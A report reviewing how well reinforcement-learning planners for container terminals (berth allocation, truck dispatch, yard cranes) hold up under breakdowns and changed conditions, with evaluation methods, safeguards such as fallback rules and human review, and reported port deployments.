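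The main baseline was a rule that picks the ship and berth with the highest ratio of priority to handling time. This rule is reasonably strong, since it gives the best possible order for a single berth when all ships are already waiting. Kuklys also tested first come, first served and a strict priority rule, but their costs were several hundred per cent higher than the main baseline's.

As breakdowns became more frequent, the agent's lead over the main baseline fell gradually from 19.6 to 6.4 per cent. At a moderate rate of 0.02 breakdowns per time unit, or about two across the port during one average handling time, the agent kept 95 per cent of its lead. The length of the breakdowns changed the result by at most one percentage point.

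Slower berths caused slightly more trouble than closed ones. Kuklys suggests that this is because a closed berth resembles an occupied one, which the agent had seen in training, while a slower berth resembles nothing it had seen. Breakdowns also lengthened the waits of high-priority ships more under the agent than under the baseline rule, which may partly explain why the agent's lead shrank. As with the truck dispatcher under unfamiliar truck speeds, only a comparison with a retrained agent would show how much of the drop comes from the mismatch with training.

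Both theses generated their test cases much as the agent's developers had. A third Delft thesis, Lemut's *The Robustness of the GNN approach in application of different data-generation methods* (2026), tested the agent on data generated in other ways, including real-world scenarios. There the agent generally did only about as well as the simple rules, and it did particularly badly when handling times changed. Its large lead in Kuklys's tests therefore probably depends on cases that resemble the training data. Changes in handling times seem to affect this agent more than wrong arrival times do.

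No comparable tests of learned crane schedulers or vehicle dispatchers seem to exist, so the closest evidence on machine breakdowns comes from factories. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* compared a learned policy with 12 dispatching rules under random machine breakdowns, averaging 100 runs per case. The policy equalled or beat the best rule in 19 of 20 small cases. Its makespan was about 3 per cent shorter than the average of the rules, but a factory would use one of the better rules, so the practical gain is smaller. The method was designed with machine failures in mind, so the test does not show how a policy handles conditions it was not designed for.

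*Learning-Guided Rolling Horizon Optimization for Long-Horizon Flexible Job-Shop Scheduling* (2025) uses a more demanding test that terminals could adapt. Several randomly chosen machines fail at once, and if no suitable machine is left, the job waits until the breakdown ends. The experiments also include noise in the data the planner receives. A terminal version could disable several yard cranes at once and put errors in some container records.

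In factories, prediction errors can carry over into schedules. *Addressing distributional shifts in operations management* (2023) used machine learning, but not reinforcement learning, to make predictions for job-shop scheduling. As the difference between training and test data grew, standard methods quickly lost accuracy, and the resulting schedules cost more. A yard that stacks containers by predicted pickup date could have the same problem when customers change their habits.

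### Larger yards and unfamiliar layouts

In a Leiden bachelor thesis, Wilk tested changes in structure by training separate copies of a loading policy on different scenarios. The table gives the average number of relocations in two test scenarios, each with 200 containers and five cranes working in parallel.

| Training scenario | Test with 3 container types | Test with 8 container types |
|---|---|---|
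| 45 containers, 3 types, 3 cranes | 2.40 | 96.73 |
| 45 containers, 8 types, 3 cranes | 1.27 | 96.13 |
| 200 containers, 3 types, 5 cranes | 1.27 | 96.50 |
| 200 containers, 8 types, 5 cranes | 0.97 | 95.03 |

The last two training scenarios differ only in the number of container types. Training with eight types gave better results on both tests, even the one with three types, but the differences are small and Wilk does not consider them significant.

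The training scenario mattered more in yards with 400 containers, which none of the policies had trained on. Wilk tested two policies in these yards at intervals during training, one trained on the smallest scenario in the table and the other on the last. The policy from the smallest scenario improved faster at first, but after about 20,000 training steps its results began to get worse, while the other policy's results remained stable. Further training in the small yard therefore made the policy worse in large ones, and a team that monitored only the small yard might not have noticed.

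Wilk attributes this mainly to a lack of diversity in the small scenario, which had three container types, while the large yards had eight or 16. But the small scenario also had fewer containers and cranes, and Wilk adds that the learning rate may have been too high for it, so the test cannot isolate the effect of diversity. With only one crane, training on a small, uniform scenario worked well, and in the yard with 16 types it gave better results than training on a medium-sized scenario.

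Wilk tested only the two trained policies on the 400-container yards, so the results show which training scenario was better, but not whether a simple rule or a search would have beaten both.

A warehouse study has more test cases and includes such rules. In *Topology-Aware and Highly Generalizable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Retrieval*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a shuttle that retrieves items from storage lanes. An item can leave a lane only after those in front of it, much like a container under others in a stack. The policy was trained to minimise total tardiness, the sum of delays past each item's due date.

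Li and colleagues trained the policy on one layout, with 60 items in lanes three deep, and tested it without retraining on 128 combinations of layout and due-date settings, with 12 to 120 items. One combination matched the training set-up except for newly drawn due dates. The policy had lower average tardiness than both main rules in 119 cases. All nine exceptions had lanes two deep. In lanes four or five deep, the policy's tardiness was often 60 to 80 per cent lower than the better rule's.

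These margins depend partly on the rules used for comparison. One main rule takes the nearest item, and the other takes the accessible item with the earliest due date. In a further comparison, Li and colleagues added random choice and a rule that accounts for both due date and travel time. All three rules clearly beat random choice, and the learned policy still performed best. But none of the rules accounts for what lies behind an accessible item.

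Suppose each retrieval takes 20 minutes. Lane 1 has item P, due at minute 100, in front of item Q, due at minute 40. Lane 2 has only item R, due at minute 60. The earliest-due-date rule takes R, then P, then Q, so Q is 20 minutes late. Taking P, then Q, then R would deliver everything on time. A rule could find this order by ranking each lane by the most urgent item anywhere in it.

Such a rule needs no learning, and Li and colleagues did not test one. The policy's advantage was greatest in deep lanes, where the rules leave out more items, so part of it may come from including blocked items. The study is good evidence that one policy can work in many layouts of the same kind, but weaker evidence that this requires learning. In a container yard, the crane can also move a blocking container to another stack, which the warehouse model does not include.

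### A competent policy with the wrong goal

A policy that performs poorly under new conditions may still have its skills but use them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, under distribution shift. The policy pursues a stand-in that matched the intended goal in training but no longer does, which can happen even if the reward is correct. As *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) explains, this requires either training conditions that are not diverse enough or a stand-in that correlates with the goal only in training.

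If every quay crane in the simulator takes two minutes per container, the crane with the fewest trucks always runs out first, so a policy can keep all cranes busy by keeping the numbers of trucks equal. Suppose that at the terminal, crane A still takes two minutes, but a fault has slowed crane B to six. A has three trucks waiting and will run out in six minutes, while B has two and will run out in 12. One truck is free now, another will be free in five minutes, and both need six minutes to reach either crane. A policy that equalizes truck numbers sends the first truck to B, which leaves A idle for five minutes until the second arrives. Sending the first truck to A and the second to B would keep both cranes busy during that time.

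If the first truck goes to crane A and the second to crane B, both arrive in time. A policy that equalises truck numbers sends the first truck to B instead, so the second reaches A at minute 11, after A has been idle for five minutes. Equalising truck numbers kept the cranes busy in training, but it no longer does.

Including a few such cases in training may not be enough. If they occur in one simulated shift in 1,000 and the stand-in then adds 60 minutes of idle time, the average loss is less than four seconds per shift, which random variation between shifts would easily hide. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that training can nearly maximise the average reward and still produce a policy with the wrong goal, if the situations that distinguish that goal from the right one are rare enough.

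To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of skill, a team could test the policy under two unfamiliar conditions. In the first, all cranes slow down equally, so the crane with the fewest trucks is still the first to run out. In the second, only one crane slows down, so distributing trucks evenly conflicts with the goal of keeping idle time low. The team would record idle time and how evenly the policy distributes trucks, and compare the idle time with that of a policy trained under those two conditions.

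| Explanation | All cranes slow | One crane slow |
|---|---|---|
| The policy learned the intended goal | Little extra idle time | Little extra idle time |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Little extra idle time | Much extra idle time, truck numbers still equal |
| Loss of skill | Much extra idle time | Much extra idle time, truck numbers unequal |

The policy's input must include each crane's speed or the time until it runs out of trucks. Otherwise the policy cannot tell the slow crane from the others, and the test measures the effect of missing information instead. The team also has to guess the stand-in in advance and may need to try several.

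Geurts, Kuklys and Wilk did not run a test of this kind, and neither did Jin and colleagues for the Ningbo-Zhoushan dispatcher, though one may exist for another terminal planner. Kuklys's finding on high-priority ships would be a good starting point, because the agent still beat every rule while delaying the ships that mattered most. It may have favoured ships with short handling times, for example, or just handled priorities less well under breakdowns. Test cases in which the high-priority ships also have the longest handling times would help distinguish these explanations.

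## Methods for keeping a planner reliable under change

The most direct response to distribution shift is to train the policy on more varied conditions, so that fewer conditions at the terminal are new to it. A terminal can also retrain the policy later, leave part of the decision to a solver, or monitor the planner and replace its decisions when they look bad.

### Training in many simulators

Domain randomisation draws new simulator parameters for each training run. For a truck dispatcher, these parameters, written ξ, might include crane handling times, truck speeds and the number of working yard cranes. If C(π, ξ) is the cost of policy π under those parameters, such as quay crane idle time, training looks for the policy that minimises

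E_{ξ∼p}[C(π, ξ)]

where p is the distribution from which the simulator draws ξ. The training team chooses p, and thereby decides how much each condition counts.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that this method can help when the real system lies within or near the range of training conditions, but guarantees nothing for arbitrary conditions. It adds that too wide a range can make the policy overcautious. For example, a dispatcher trained on quay cranes that take anywhere from one to six minutes per container might keep a long queue at every crane, leaving trucks waiting needlessly when all cranes take two minutes.

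A simulator may also combine conditions unrealistically. Wind slows all the quay cranes at once. If a simulator slows each of 16 cranes independently with a probability of 10 per cent, all 16 are slow together in one run in 10¹⁶. The policy would never train on a storm, even though the range of speeds simulated for each crane includes storm speeds.

The robotics text recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising what remains uncertain. Jin and colleagues did the first step by fitting their simulator to port data. Other methods adjust the range of randomised conditions during training. Some widen it as the policy improves, according to *AgentRobustBench* (2026). In *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the conditions. It favours conditions where the policy earns a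 high reward, with a bonus for variety, so conditions where the policy performs very poorly may get little training.

### Average, tail and worst case

A policy can perform well on average but badly under rare conditions. Suppose 90 per cent of shifts are normal, 8 per cent have strong wind and 2 per cent have a crane breakdown. The table gives invented idle times for three policies, in minutes per shift.

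| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shift | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Strong wind | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Crane breakdown | 150 | 110 | 80 |
| Average over all shifts | 25.8 | 27.9 | 42.4 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 78 | 54 | 64 |
| Worst case | 150 | 110 | 80 |

Domain randomisation with these frequencies selects A. Minimising the worst-case cost, max C(π, ξ) over all ξ, selects C, although C has twice as much idle time as A in a normal shift. Minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α = 0.9, which is the average cost over the worst 10 per cent of cases, selects B.

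A planner can also combine the average with the tail. *Decoupling Readiness from Release for Tail-Aware Scheduling of Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026), a paper on scheduling computer workloads, minimises

β E[T] + κ CVaR_α(T)

where T is the time a job takes from start to finish. With idle time in place of T and β = 1, policy A is best as long as κ is below about 0.09, and B is best above that. C is never best, because B beats it on both measures.

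The worst-case objective needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on the most extreme condition the team includes. If one condition is a power failure that stops every crane for the whole shift, all policies have the same worst case, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them.

Tail objectives need more simulation because only 100 of 1,000 simulated shifts fall in the worst 10 per cent. *Diffusion Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Version Age of Information Scheduling* (2026) trains its value network to predict the whole distribution of returns, so the program can calculate the tail from that distribution. QR-DQN, from the Leiden benchmark, could be used in the same way, but it normally ranks actions by their average return.

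Training a planner well on a tail objective may still change little. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) found only small differences between risk-averse and ordinary policies on an eight-stage assignment problem, and explains that risk is hard to control in that problem. Similarly, a terminal dispatcher can send trucks away from a broken crane but cannot shorten the repair.

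### Does variety cost performance under normal conditions?

Jin and colleagues found that broader training helped their truck dispatcher handle an unfamiliar number of cranes but made it slightly worse in the base configuration. Outside ports, Park, Kwon and Kim (2026) found no such decline in *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (this is not the Park quoted by Arab News). They trained a planner for a power plant that pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and generates power when it is expensive. One policy commits the plant to a schedule for the next day, and another adjusts its output every five minutes.

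Park and colleagues trained the five-minute policy on seven kinds of artificial schedule plus 2,000 schedules from a trained day-ahead policy, the kind it would meet in use. An otherwise identical policy trained only on those 2,000 earned $260 a day less across the whole benchmark and $261 a day less on the kind of schedule expected in use. The team concludes that the artificial schedules improve learning in general, as well as preparing the policy for unusual days.

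The electricity prices were synthetic, and the comparison appears to involve one trained policy of each kind. The team's significance test (p = 0.008) shows that the advantage is consistent across kinds of schedule, but another pair of training runs might give a different result. The team made the artificial schedules realistic in one important way by building only schedules that the plant could deliver.

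Narrow training sometimes works better than broad training. In *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026), the policy trained on the same problem size as the test always performed best, although policies trained on other sizes were only slightly worse. A terminal therefore has to compare broad and narrow training on its own cases.

### Retraining on recent data

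No range of training conditions will cover every change a terminal makes over the years. When it buys a new type of crane, its engineers can train a new policy from scratch or fine-tune the old one, which means continuing its training on new data for a shorter time.

Fine-tuning can destroy earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the same weights handle all conditions, and training only on recent data does not penalise changes that make the policy worse under older ones. A dispatching policy fine-tuned on three calm months may get worse at handling storms, and its score during those months will not show the decline.

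A common remedy is to keep older conditions in the training mix:

L = (1 − m) L_recent + m L_old

where each L is the average training loss on one set of conditions and m is the share of older ones. A larger m protects old skills better but slows adaptation to the new crane. Park and colleagues did something similar by keeping the seven artificial kinds of schedule when they retrained the five-minute policy. A second round of training for both policies raised revenue by an average of $1,160 a day, but the effect was not positive in every training run. A retrained policy therefore needs the same tests as a new one.

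Recent records also don't show what would have happened after a different decision. They may show that a truck went to crane 3 and arrived late, but not when it would have reached crane 5. Engineers can use the records to update the simulator, where the policy can try both options. Van Remmerden and colleagues, whose scheduler learns directly from stored schedules, warn that such data may not be enough when breakdowns and new jobs interrupt the work. They recommend monitoring the job mix, processing times and machine availability for changes that may require retraining.

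Retraining is too slow for short disruptions such as a windy afternoon, though it is fast enough when a yard adds a storage block. Jin's simpler truck dispatcher took about 33 hours to train in full.

### Moving to a new terminal

A new terminal may change the layout, the fleet and the rules at once. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review of learned scheduling, distinguishes between transferring a trained policy and reusing its design. A team that trains new weights for each site has reused only the design. The review finds evidence that trained policies can handle larger problems of the same kind, but no evidence that one policy works across different kinds of scheduling problem.

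*PortAgent*, from December 2025, avoids retraining by having a large language model write a new planning program. The user supplies the road network, the vehicles and their jobs, and the local rules in ordinary language. The model looks up a worked example, formulates an optimisation problem, writes the code and fixes any errors that appear when the code runs. A conventional solver then calculates the routes, so the system uses no reinforcement learning.

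The tests used a single network with 20 nodes and 30 AGVs. They covered three rule changes: a closed road, a road forbidden to certain trucks, and a compulsory stretch of route for dangerous goods. Combining each rule with five sets of journeys and three styles of wording gave 45 cases. The code ran in all 45 and gave the correct answer in 42, after an average of 83 seconds.

In the three failures, the language model misread a rule. In one of them, it confined a vehicle's entire journey to the compulsory stretch. The code still ran without an error message, and the researchers found the mistakes by comparing the answers with programs that a human expert had written for every case. A terminal that used PortAgent to avoid hiring such an expert would not have those programs for comparison.

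The paper also found no statistically significant effect of the user's expertise, and so concludes that expertise makes no difference. Mathematical wording succeeded in all 15 cases and everyday wording in 13, but groups of 15 are too small to rule out a real difference.

PortAgent may well speed up the addition of a local rule, but the evidence that it eases the move to a new terminal is weak, because all 45 cases use the same road network. Each AGV also has its job from the start, so the system never assigns containers to vehicles. The basic model minimises total distance and doesn't include collisions or queues, and the three rules apply to each vehicle separately. The task is therefore 30 separate route problems, which is much easier than coordinating 30 AGVs in traffic.

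### Sharing the decision with a solver

A policy can guide a search without weakening its guarantee, as long as it doesn't remove any options. In the earlier relocation example, moving container 4 to stack B leads to three relocations in total, and moving it to C leads to four. Suppose a policy wrongly ranks C above B. If the policy only sets the order in which an exact search examines moves, the search takes longer but still finds the three-relocation plan. If the policy removes B from the search, the solver returns four relocations and can prove only that no remaining plan is better. Liu and colleagues point out that a solver's guarantee covers only the choices that the learned part leaves open.

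In other combinations, the policy proposes a plan and a solver repairs it. Liu and colleagues describe a factory scheduler that predicts starting times, derives the order of jobs on each machine from them, and then uses linear programming to find feasible times for that order. The solver makes the plan workable but cannot change the order, so a poor order still gives a poor schedule.

Park and colleagues used projection, which replaces an impossible decision with a possible one. If the day-ahead policy commits the plant to more power than it can produce, the program reduces the commitment to the maximum. With projection and action masks, the planner earned $3,313 a day more than with penalties alone, and median undeliverable power fell to zero. *Navigating Demand Uncertainty in Container Shipping* (2025) uses projection for stowage plans, which assign containers to places on a ship, and reports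 that the plans remained robust when conditions differed from training. Like an action mask, projection cannot enforce a constraint that was left out of the program.

A terminal could also use the policy's plan immediately and look for a better one while work begins. *BOLT* provides some evidence for this from simulated factory breakdowns. The policy made a new plan in 7 seconds for 50 modules and 14 seconds for 80. A genetic algorithm needed 33 to 120 seconds to produce a better one, at which point the policy's plans were 4.8 to 9.5 per cent longer than the algorithm's. CP-SAT, a general-purpose solver, did worse than the policy at every time limit tested. However, by the time a better plan is found, the first jobs may already have made it impossible.

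### Robust schedules without learning

Conventional optimisation can also account for uncertain handling times. *Robust multi-equipment scheduling for U-shaped container terminals* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to schedule quay cranes, vehicles and yard cranes together. The algorithm searches for plans with a short makespan and gaps between operations that can absorb delays.

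The method of Cai and colleagues favours many evenly spread gaps in a plan and gives more weight to gaps near operations with variable times. Suppose two plans have the same makespan and 60 seconds of gaps in total. If one plan has all 60 seconds just before the last operation, a 15-second delay at the start pushes back every operation before that gap. With three 20-second gaps spread through the other plan, the first gap absorbs the delay.

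One study compared a new method for handling uncertainty with four others in 32 settings, with 16 to 2,000 containers, and simulated each plan 20,000 times. All five methods used the same genetic algorithm. The new method had the best average makespan in 19 settings. Stochastic programming, which minimises the average over random scenarios, was best in three, and worst-case optimisation in one. Ranking by average makespan puts worst-case optimisation at a disadvantage because it aims to improve the worst case, not the average.

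In the largest and most uncertain setting, the new method's plan took 14 hours to compute and about 70 hours to carry out, with the latter 2 to 5 per cent less than for the other plans. With 30 containers, computing a plan took about two minutes, so a terminal could periodically replan a short stretch of work. Cai and colleagues think that methods that react to events are better suited to sudden equipment failures.

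The comparison did not include a learned policy. The learned planner for a U-shaped terminal described earlier was tested only against search heuristics that did not prepare for uncertainty, so the robust method would be a harder test for it. *Robust Metaheuristics under Uncertainty for Berth Allocation and Quay Crane Assignment* (2026) reviews methods that planners at the quay could be tested against.

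### Checking a plan in simulation before release

Before releasing a plan, a program can copy the terminal's current state into a simulator, test both the learned plan and a dispatching rule's plan there, and choose the better one. A simulator that receives live data from the real system is often called a digital twin.

Zhang, Kurkure and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Adaptive Scheduling*, used a digital twin to guide scheduling on computer clusters. In preliminary tests, the method consistently beat common fixed rules and took a few seconds per scheduling cycle. That is fast enough for planning a crane's next ten jobs, but a truck dispatcher may have only a few seconds for the whole decision.

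*Towards a Digital Twin Modeling Method for Container Terminal Port* (2025) presents a digital twin of a terminal's stacking cranes and reports that the twin closely matches the real equipment. The paper proposes using the twin to test stacking scenarios but does not report using it to approve or reject a learned planner's decisions.

Checking a planner in simulation cannot reveal errors in the simulator. In *Advancing container port traffic simulation*, Chen, Qu and colleagues emphasise that training and evaluating truck dispatchers both depend on accurate simulation, and they use machine learning to model intersections more accurately.

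### Detecting unfamiliar states

The simplest detector compares each input with its range in training. It would have flagged Jin and colleagues' test with 1,200 tasks, where the cranes' task lists were probably longer than any in training. But it can miss unfamiliar combinations. For a broken crane with no queue and 40 tasks left, each value may be within its training range, even if that combination never lasted more than a minute in training. The detector can also miss a wrong departure date if the date is within the usual range.

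More sensitive detectors compare whole states with the training data. Curtis and colleagues use their learned distribution of training conditions and a value function to help a robot planner recognise unfamiliar situations. More sensitive detectors also raise more false alarms. A dispatcher that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day, so a 1 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 86 false alarms daily.

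A policy may still perform well in an unfamiliar state. Jin and colleagues' policy beat the port heuristic even when truck speeds became random, so a system that switched to the heuristic whenever it detected unfamiliar speeds would have increased idle time. It is safer to switch when there is evidence, for example from a simulation, that the heuristic would do better.

### Switching to a rule or asking a planner

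Van Remmerden and colleagues recommend keeping a feasible fallback policy. The choice of fallback matters. BOLT tested replacing all of the policy's vehicle decisions with a fixed rule. One rule raised the makespan by 11 to 20 per cent, but the policy combined with the nearest-vehicle rule still beat the best pair of fixed rules in at least 16 of 20 cases in each setting. The fallback also has to produce a valid decision before the deadline, so it should be simple to compute.

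A fallback controller can take over before a deadline even if the policy has made no obvious mistake. In Park and colleagues' power plant, the reservoir has to end each day at a set level. A fixed controller always runs for the last hour, and takes over up to five hours earlier if reaching the target would take more than 90 per cent of the plant's capacity to change the level. This reduced the spread in the final level to about one twenty-sixth of the spread in the day-ahead plans. At a terminal, a similar controller could give all trucks to a ship once handling its remaining containers before departure would take 90 per cent of the cranes' capacity. Other ships would then have to wait, and no controller could make up the time if it took over too late.

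A human planner can approve individual decisions only when there is enough time to review them. A person can review a berth plan or a yard crane's schedule for the next hour, but a dispatching policy that decides every ten seconds makes 360 decisions an hour. For truck dispatching, people can realistically approve each new version of the policy, set limits for it and handle exceptions.

Factories provide some evidence that such arrangements are practical. Liu and colleagues describe a system at the computer maker Lenovo that covers 43 production lines in four plants, where planners review and change the schedules. The source they cite does not report how often planners had to step in or whether they did so in time. A system that considers both learned and rule-based schedules ran for a year in a chip factory.

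These are two of the review's ten cases of regular use or physical trials, none of which took place at a container terminal. The review is not exhaustive, so a terminal may have tested such safeguards without being included. The terminal tests of varied training, robust scheduling and PortAgent were all run on computers, not on real cranes or vehicles.

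## How planners are evaluated and what ports report

Nearly all the evidence on learned planners comes from simulation, where researchers choose the baseline, the test cases and the time limits. Those choices can determine which planner performs best. Ports measure the performance of real cranes and vehicles, but they usually compare one period with an earlier one, and much else may have changed in between.

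### A fair comparison

A comparison of two planners is fair if both solve the same problem with the same information, computers and time, and if their plans must pass the same checks before use. Liu and colleagues call this a system-equivalent comparison. The time must include every step between the request and a usable order. Suppose a network produces a plan in 0.1 seconds, but the program generates 200 plans one after another and then spends five seconds checking the best one. The planner takes 25 seconds, so a competing search should get 25 seconds too.

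A time limit on the solver can also make a policy look closer to the optimum than it is. Liu and colleagues describe a factory study that stopped the solver CPLEX after 1,800 seconds and used its best plan as the reference, even where CPLEX had not proved it optimal. If the solver's plan took 110 minutes, the true optimum 100 and the policy's plan 112, the policy would seem to be about 2 per cent above the optimum when it was 12 per cent above.

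Training is a separate cost, and it matters less the more decisions the policy makes before the terminal has to replace it because of a new crane type or layout. Liu and colleagues found no common basis in the literature for comparing costs over a policy's lifetime.

The baseline needs as much tuning as the policy. A team that tries 50 training set-ups for its network should also try 50 settings for the dispatching rule (for example, how far ahead it looks) and tune both on the same cases. Random choice is a useful extra baseline because it exposes weak rules, as it did in Zhang and Cai's relocation study and in the Ningbo-Zhoushan tests.

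Both planners should also face the same cases. Factory scheduling has shared collections of test problems that date from 1993, and relocation has standard bays, but truck dispatchers usually compete in a simulator that one of the competing teams has built. Even there, using identical cases makes a large difference. Suppose idle time varies between shifts with a standard deviation of 1,500 seconds. If each planner gets its own 100 random shifts, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

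1,500 × √(2/100) ≈ 212 seconds

so a gain of 200 seconds could easily be chance. If both planners get the same 100 shifts, and the difference between them varies by only 300 seconds from shift to shift, the standard error falls to 300/√100 = 30 seconds. The simulator has to attach each random handling time to a container, not to the order in which events occur. Otherwise the two planners face different delays as soon as they make different decisions.

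Testing a policy on new random shifts does not show how much of its result depends on luck in training. Suppose a team trains the same network five times from different random starting weights, and the five policies reduce idle time by 12, 9, 11, −2 and 10 per cent. The average is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 15. If the team reported only its best run, readers would see a gain of 12 per cent. A terminal may reasonably install the best of the five policies, but it should choose that policy on one set of cases and measure its gain on another, because the best policy's lead on any set is partly due to chance.

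Tests should also cover conditions that training did not, and the team should choose these conditions before it sees any results. An undated study of a single yard crane, *集装箱码头堆场龙门吊调度强化学习法*, shows why the choice matters. It reports that a Q-learning policy beat simple rules, such as serving the nearest truck, when trucks arrived at long intervals and when their destinations were close together. Long intervals mean a quiet yard, but a terminal most needs a good scheduler when the yard is busy.

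### A better average with a worse tail

Suppose a team tests a learned dispatcher and a rule on the same 20 simulated shifts, and a yard crane breaks down in two of them. The table gives invented quay crane idle times in minutes.

| | Learned dispatcher | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 18 ordinary shifts | 20 | 30 |
| Each of the 2 breakdown shifts | 120 | 50 |
| Average over all 20 | 30 | 32 |
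| Median | 20 | 30 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 120 | 50 |
| Shifts with the lower idle time | 18 | 2 |

The learned dispatcher does better than the rule on three of the four summary measures. It has the better average and median, and it does better in 18 of the 20 shifts. But if a ship can absorb an hour of idle time and still leave on time, the learned dispatcher makes ships late in two shifts and the rule in none. A terminal that pays heavily for late ships should therefore prefer the rule.

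The test could also have missed the problem. If breakdowns occur at random in 10 per cent of shifts, a test of 20 shifts has about a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of including none. The learned dispatcher would then look a third better than the rule even in its worst shift.

Rarer events need far larger tests. If an event never occurs in n random shifts, it could still occur in up to about 3/n of all shifts, at 95 per cent confidence. After 100 shifts without a breakdown, breakdowns could still affect 3 per cent of shifts, or about one every 17 days at a terminal with two shifts a day. It is more efficient to simulate breakdowns deliberately, report those results separately, and weight them by how often breakdowns happen at the terminal.

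### What the literature reviews found

Terminal studies tend to meet only some of these standards. For example, the Leiden benchmark included repeated training runs but no dispatching rule, while the Ningbo-Zhoushan tests had strong baselines but did not repeat the training.

The clearest count is of how many papers explain what their authors built. In *A Systematic Review on Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Martins, Sousa and Vieira (2025) searched three databases in March 2024 for work on problems such as scheduling, routing and packing, and found 715 different papers.

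| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| No access, or not in English | 33 |
| Outside the review's scope | 221 |
| Reviews and surveys | 64 |
| States, actions or rewards not described well enough to reproduce | 99 |
| Included | 298 |

Of the 397 original papers in scope, a quarter lacked details needed to repeat the work. Some did not make clear which algorithm they used. The count does not show how many of the other 298 had a tuned baseline or several training runs, and Martins and colleagues did not assess the risk of bias or how much confidence the results deserve. They conclude that traditional optimisation still outperforms reinforcement learning on these problems, but that reinforcement learning is better suited to changing environments.

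Liu and colleagues published their review of all kinds of machine learning in scheduling in December 2025 and later extended its search to August 2026. The search found 2,408 candidate works. The team examined 148 works in full, including 90 it had added from its own knowledge of the field, and classified 101 studies in detail. They warn that these counts do not show how common any method or deployment is.

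The review found four systems with a learned component in routine use, one each in assembly planning, chip lithography, chip factory scheduling and the processing of naphtha, a petroleum product. Five more had undergone limited trials, four on computing clusters and one in physical manufacturing. None of the nine was at a port. The review separates routine use from automatic release, because a system can run every day while people approve each schedule. It finds that the evidence supports particular trade-offs between plan quality and computing time, but no general ranking of learning and optimisation.

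Reviews of port research suggest that the field is at an early stage. Grafelmann, Nellen and Jahn (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning at Container Terminals*, classified the literature on operational decisions and concluded that reinforcement learning is feasible but still faces hurdles and limitations. *A systematic review on artificial intelligence applications in seaports* finds a "significant underutilization of deep reinforcement learning" in truck and route management. *Leveraging machine learning and optimization models for enhanced seaport efficiency* covers 124 papers and lists reinforcement learning for optimisation problems as a promising research area. *Dynamic Discrete BAP Using Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on berth allocation, reports that ports rely on simple dispatching heuristics because they are fast.

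### What ports report

Yilport, a Turkish terminal operator, reports that its 31 yard cranes at Gebze made 21 per cent more moves per hour within three months of the terminal introducing software from Kaleris. The software continually analyses demand from ships, trucks and the yard, then recommends where each crane should go (Strong, 2026, *YILPORT Gebze boosts RTG productivity*). It is meant to help dispatchers decide, so the result also reflects how well people use it. The article describes the product as optimisation technology and does not mention reinforcement learning.

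Port Houston in Texas uses the same software for 142 yard cranes at two terminals that receive up to 12,000 truck visits a day. Container News' *Collaboration lifts yard crane productivity at Port Houston* reports a productivity gain of up to 20 per cent. "Up to" normally describes the best result, so the average gain may have been smaller.

Port Technology's *TBA's AI Software Improves RTG Mega-Terminal* reports that an unnamed terminal with more than 130 yard cranes put software for assigning them into full operation in July 2017 and raised machine productivity by 10 per cent. The article calls the software machine learning, a term that covers much more than reinforcement learning. In Manila, the operator ICTSI announced a live tool for choosing stacking positions, which Cyprus Shipping News describes only as "AI-powered".

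The port of Qingdao in China has used a berth-planning agent since November 2025. Planners previously had to combine 132 variables by hand and revise the berth plan several times a day. People's Daily Online's *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment* reports that the agent produces a plan within seconds, sends instructions directly to equipment and terminal systems, and has reached about 80 per cent accuracy.

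The article does not define accuracy. It could be the share of ships that moored where and when the agent had planned, or the share of plans that staff accepted without changes. Neither would show that the plans were good, since a cautious plan with long gaps between ships is easy to follow but wastes quay space. The article says the system refines its decisions with each new ship, which suggests some form of learning, but does not mention reinforcement learning. The article's example is an iron ore ship, so the result may not apply to container berths.

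Tianjin, also in China, has several separate systems. A new yard system has been in operation since January 2026, with a reported rise of 12.3 per cent in crane utilisation. The same terminal has replaced the program that dispatches its nearly 100 driverless vehicles. In *天津港*, a report for the news agency Xinhua, 刘 and 梁 (2026) write that the first version estimated trip times so poorly that vehicles could not arrive when the cranes needed them. The team combined the road network with a detailed map, revised the time estimates repeatedly, simulated many situations from past data, and tested the new version on a real ship in May.

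After a vehicle delivers an export container, the new program gives it an import container to carry back. While one ship was in port, 29 per cent of the vehicles' runs were loaded both ways, and equipment utilisation rose by 19.8 per cent. These figures come from a single day. 刘 and 梁 do not mention reinforcement learning, and the operator mentions self-learning equipment only as something to explore in future. Huawei Cloud's *Tianjin Port* describes a planning system elsewhere at the port that is built on an optimisation solver.

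The label "intelligent" covers a wide range of systems at two other Chinese ports. 冀云's *向新向上 河北力量* (2026) reports that an automated berth at Tangshan works at 120 per cent of the efficiency of traditional manual terminals. That figure combines the effects of automated quay cranes, driverless trucks and new planning software. At a terminal in Pudong, Shanghai, yard planning is one of four aims of an AI project that the transport ministry selected as a model. 中国港口协会's *交通运输部首批"人工智能+交通运输"典型应用场景项目* (2026), a notice from the China Ports Association, reports that forecasts of arriving containers are now in use, but gives no productivity figure.

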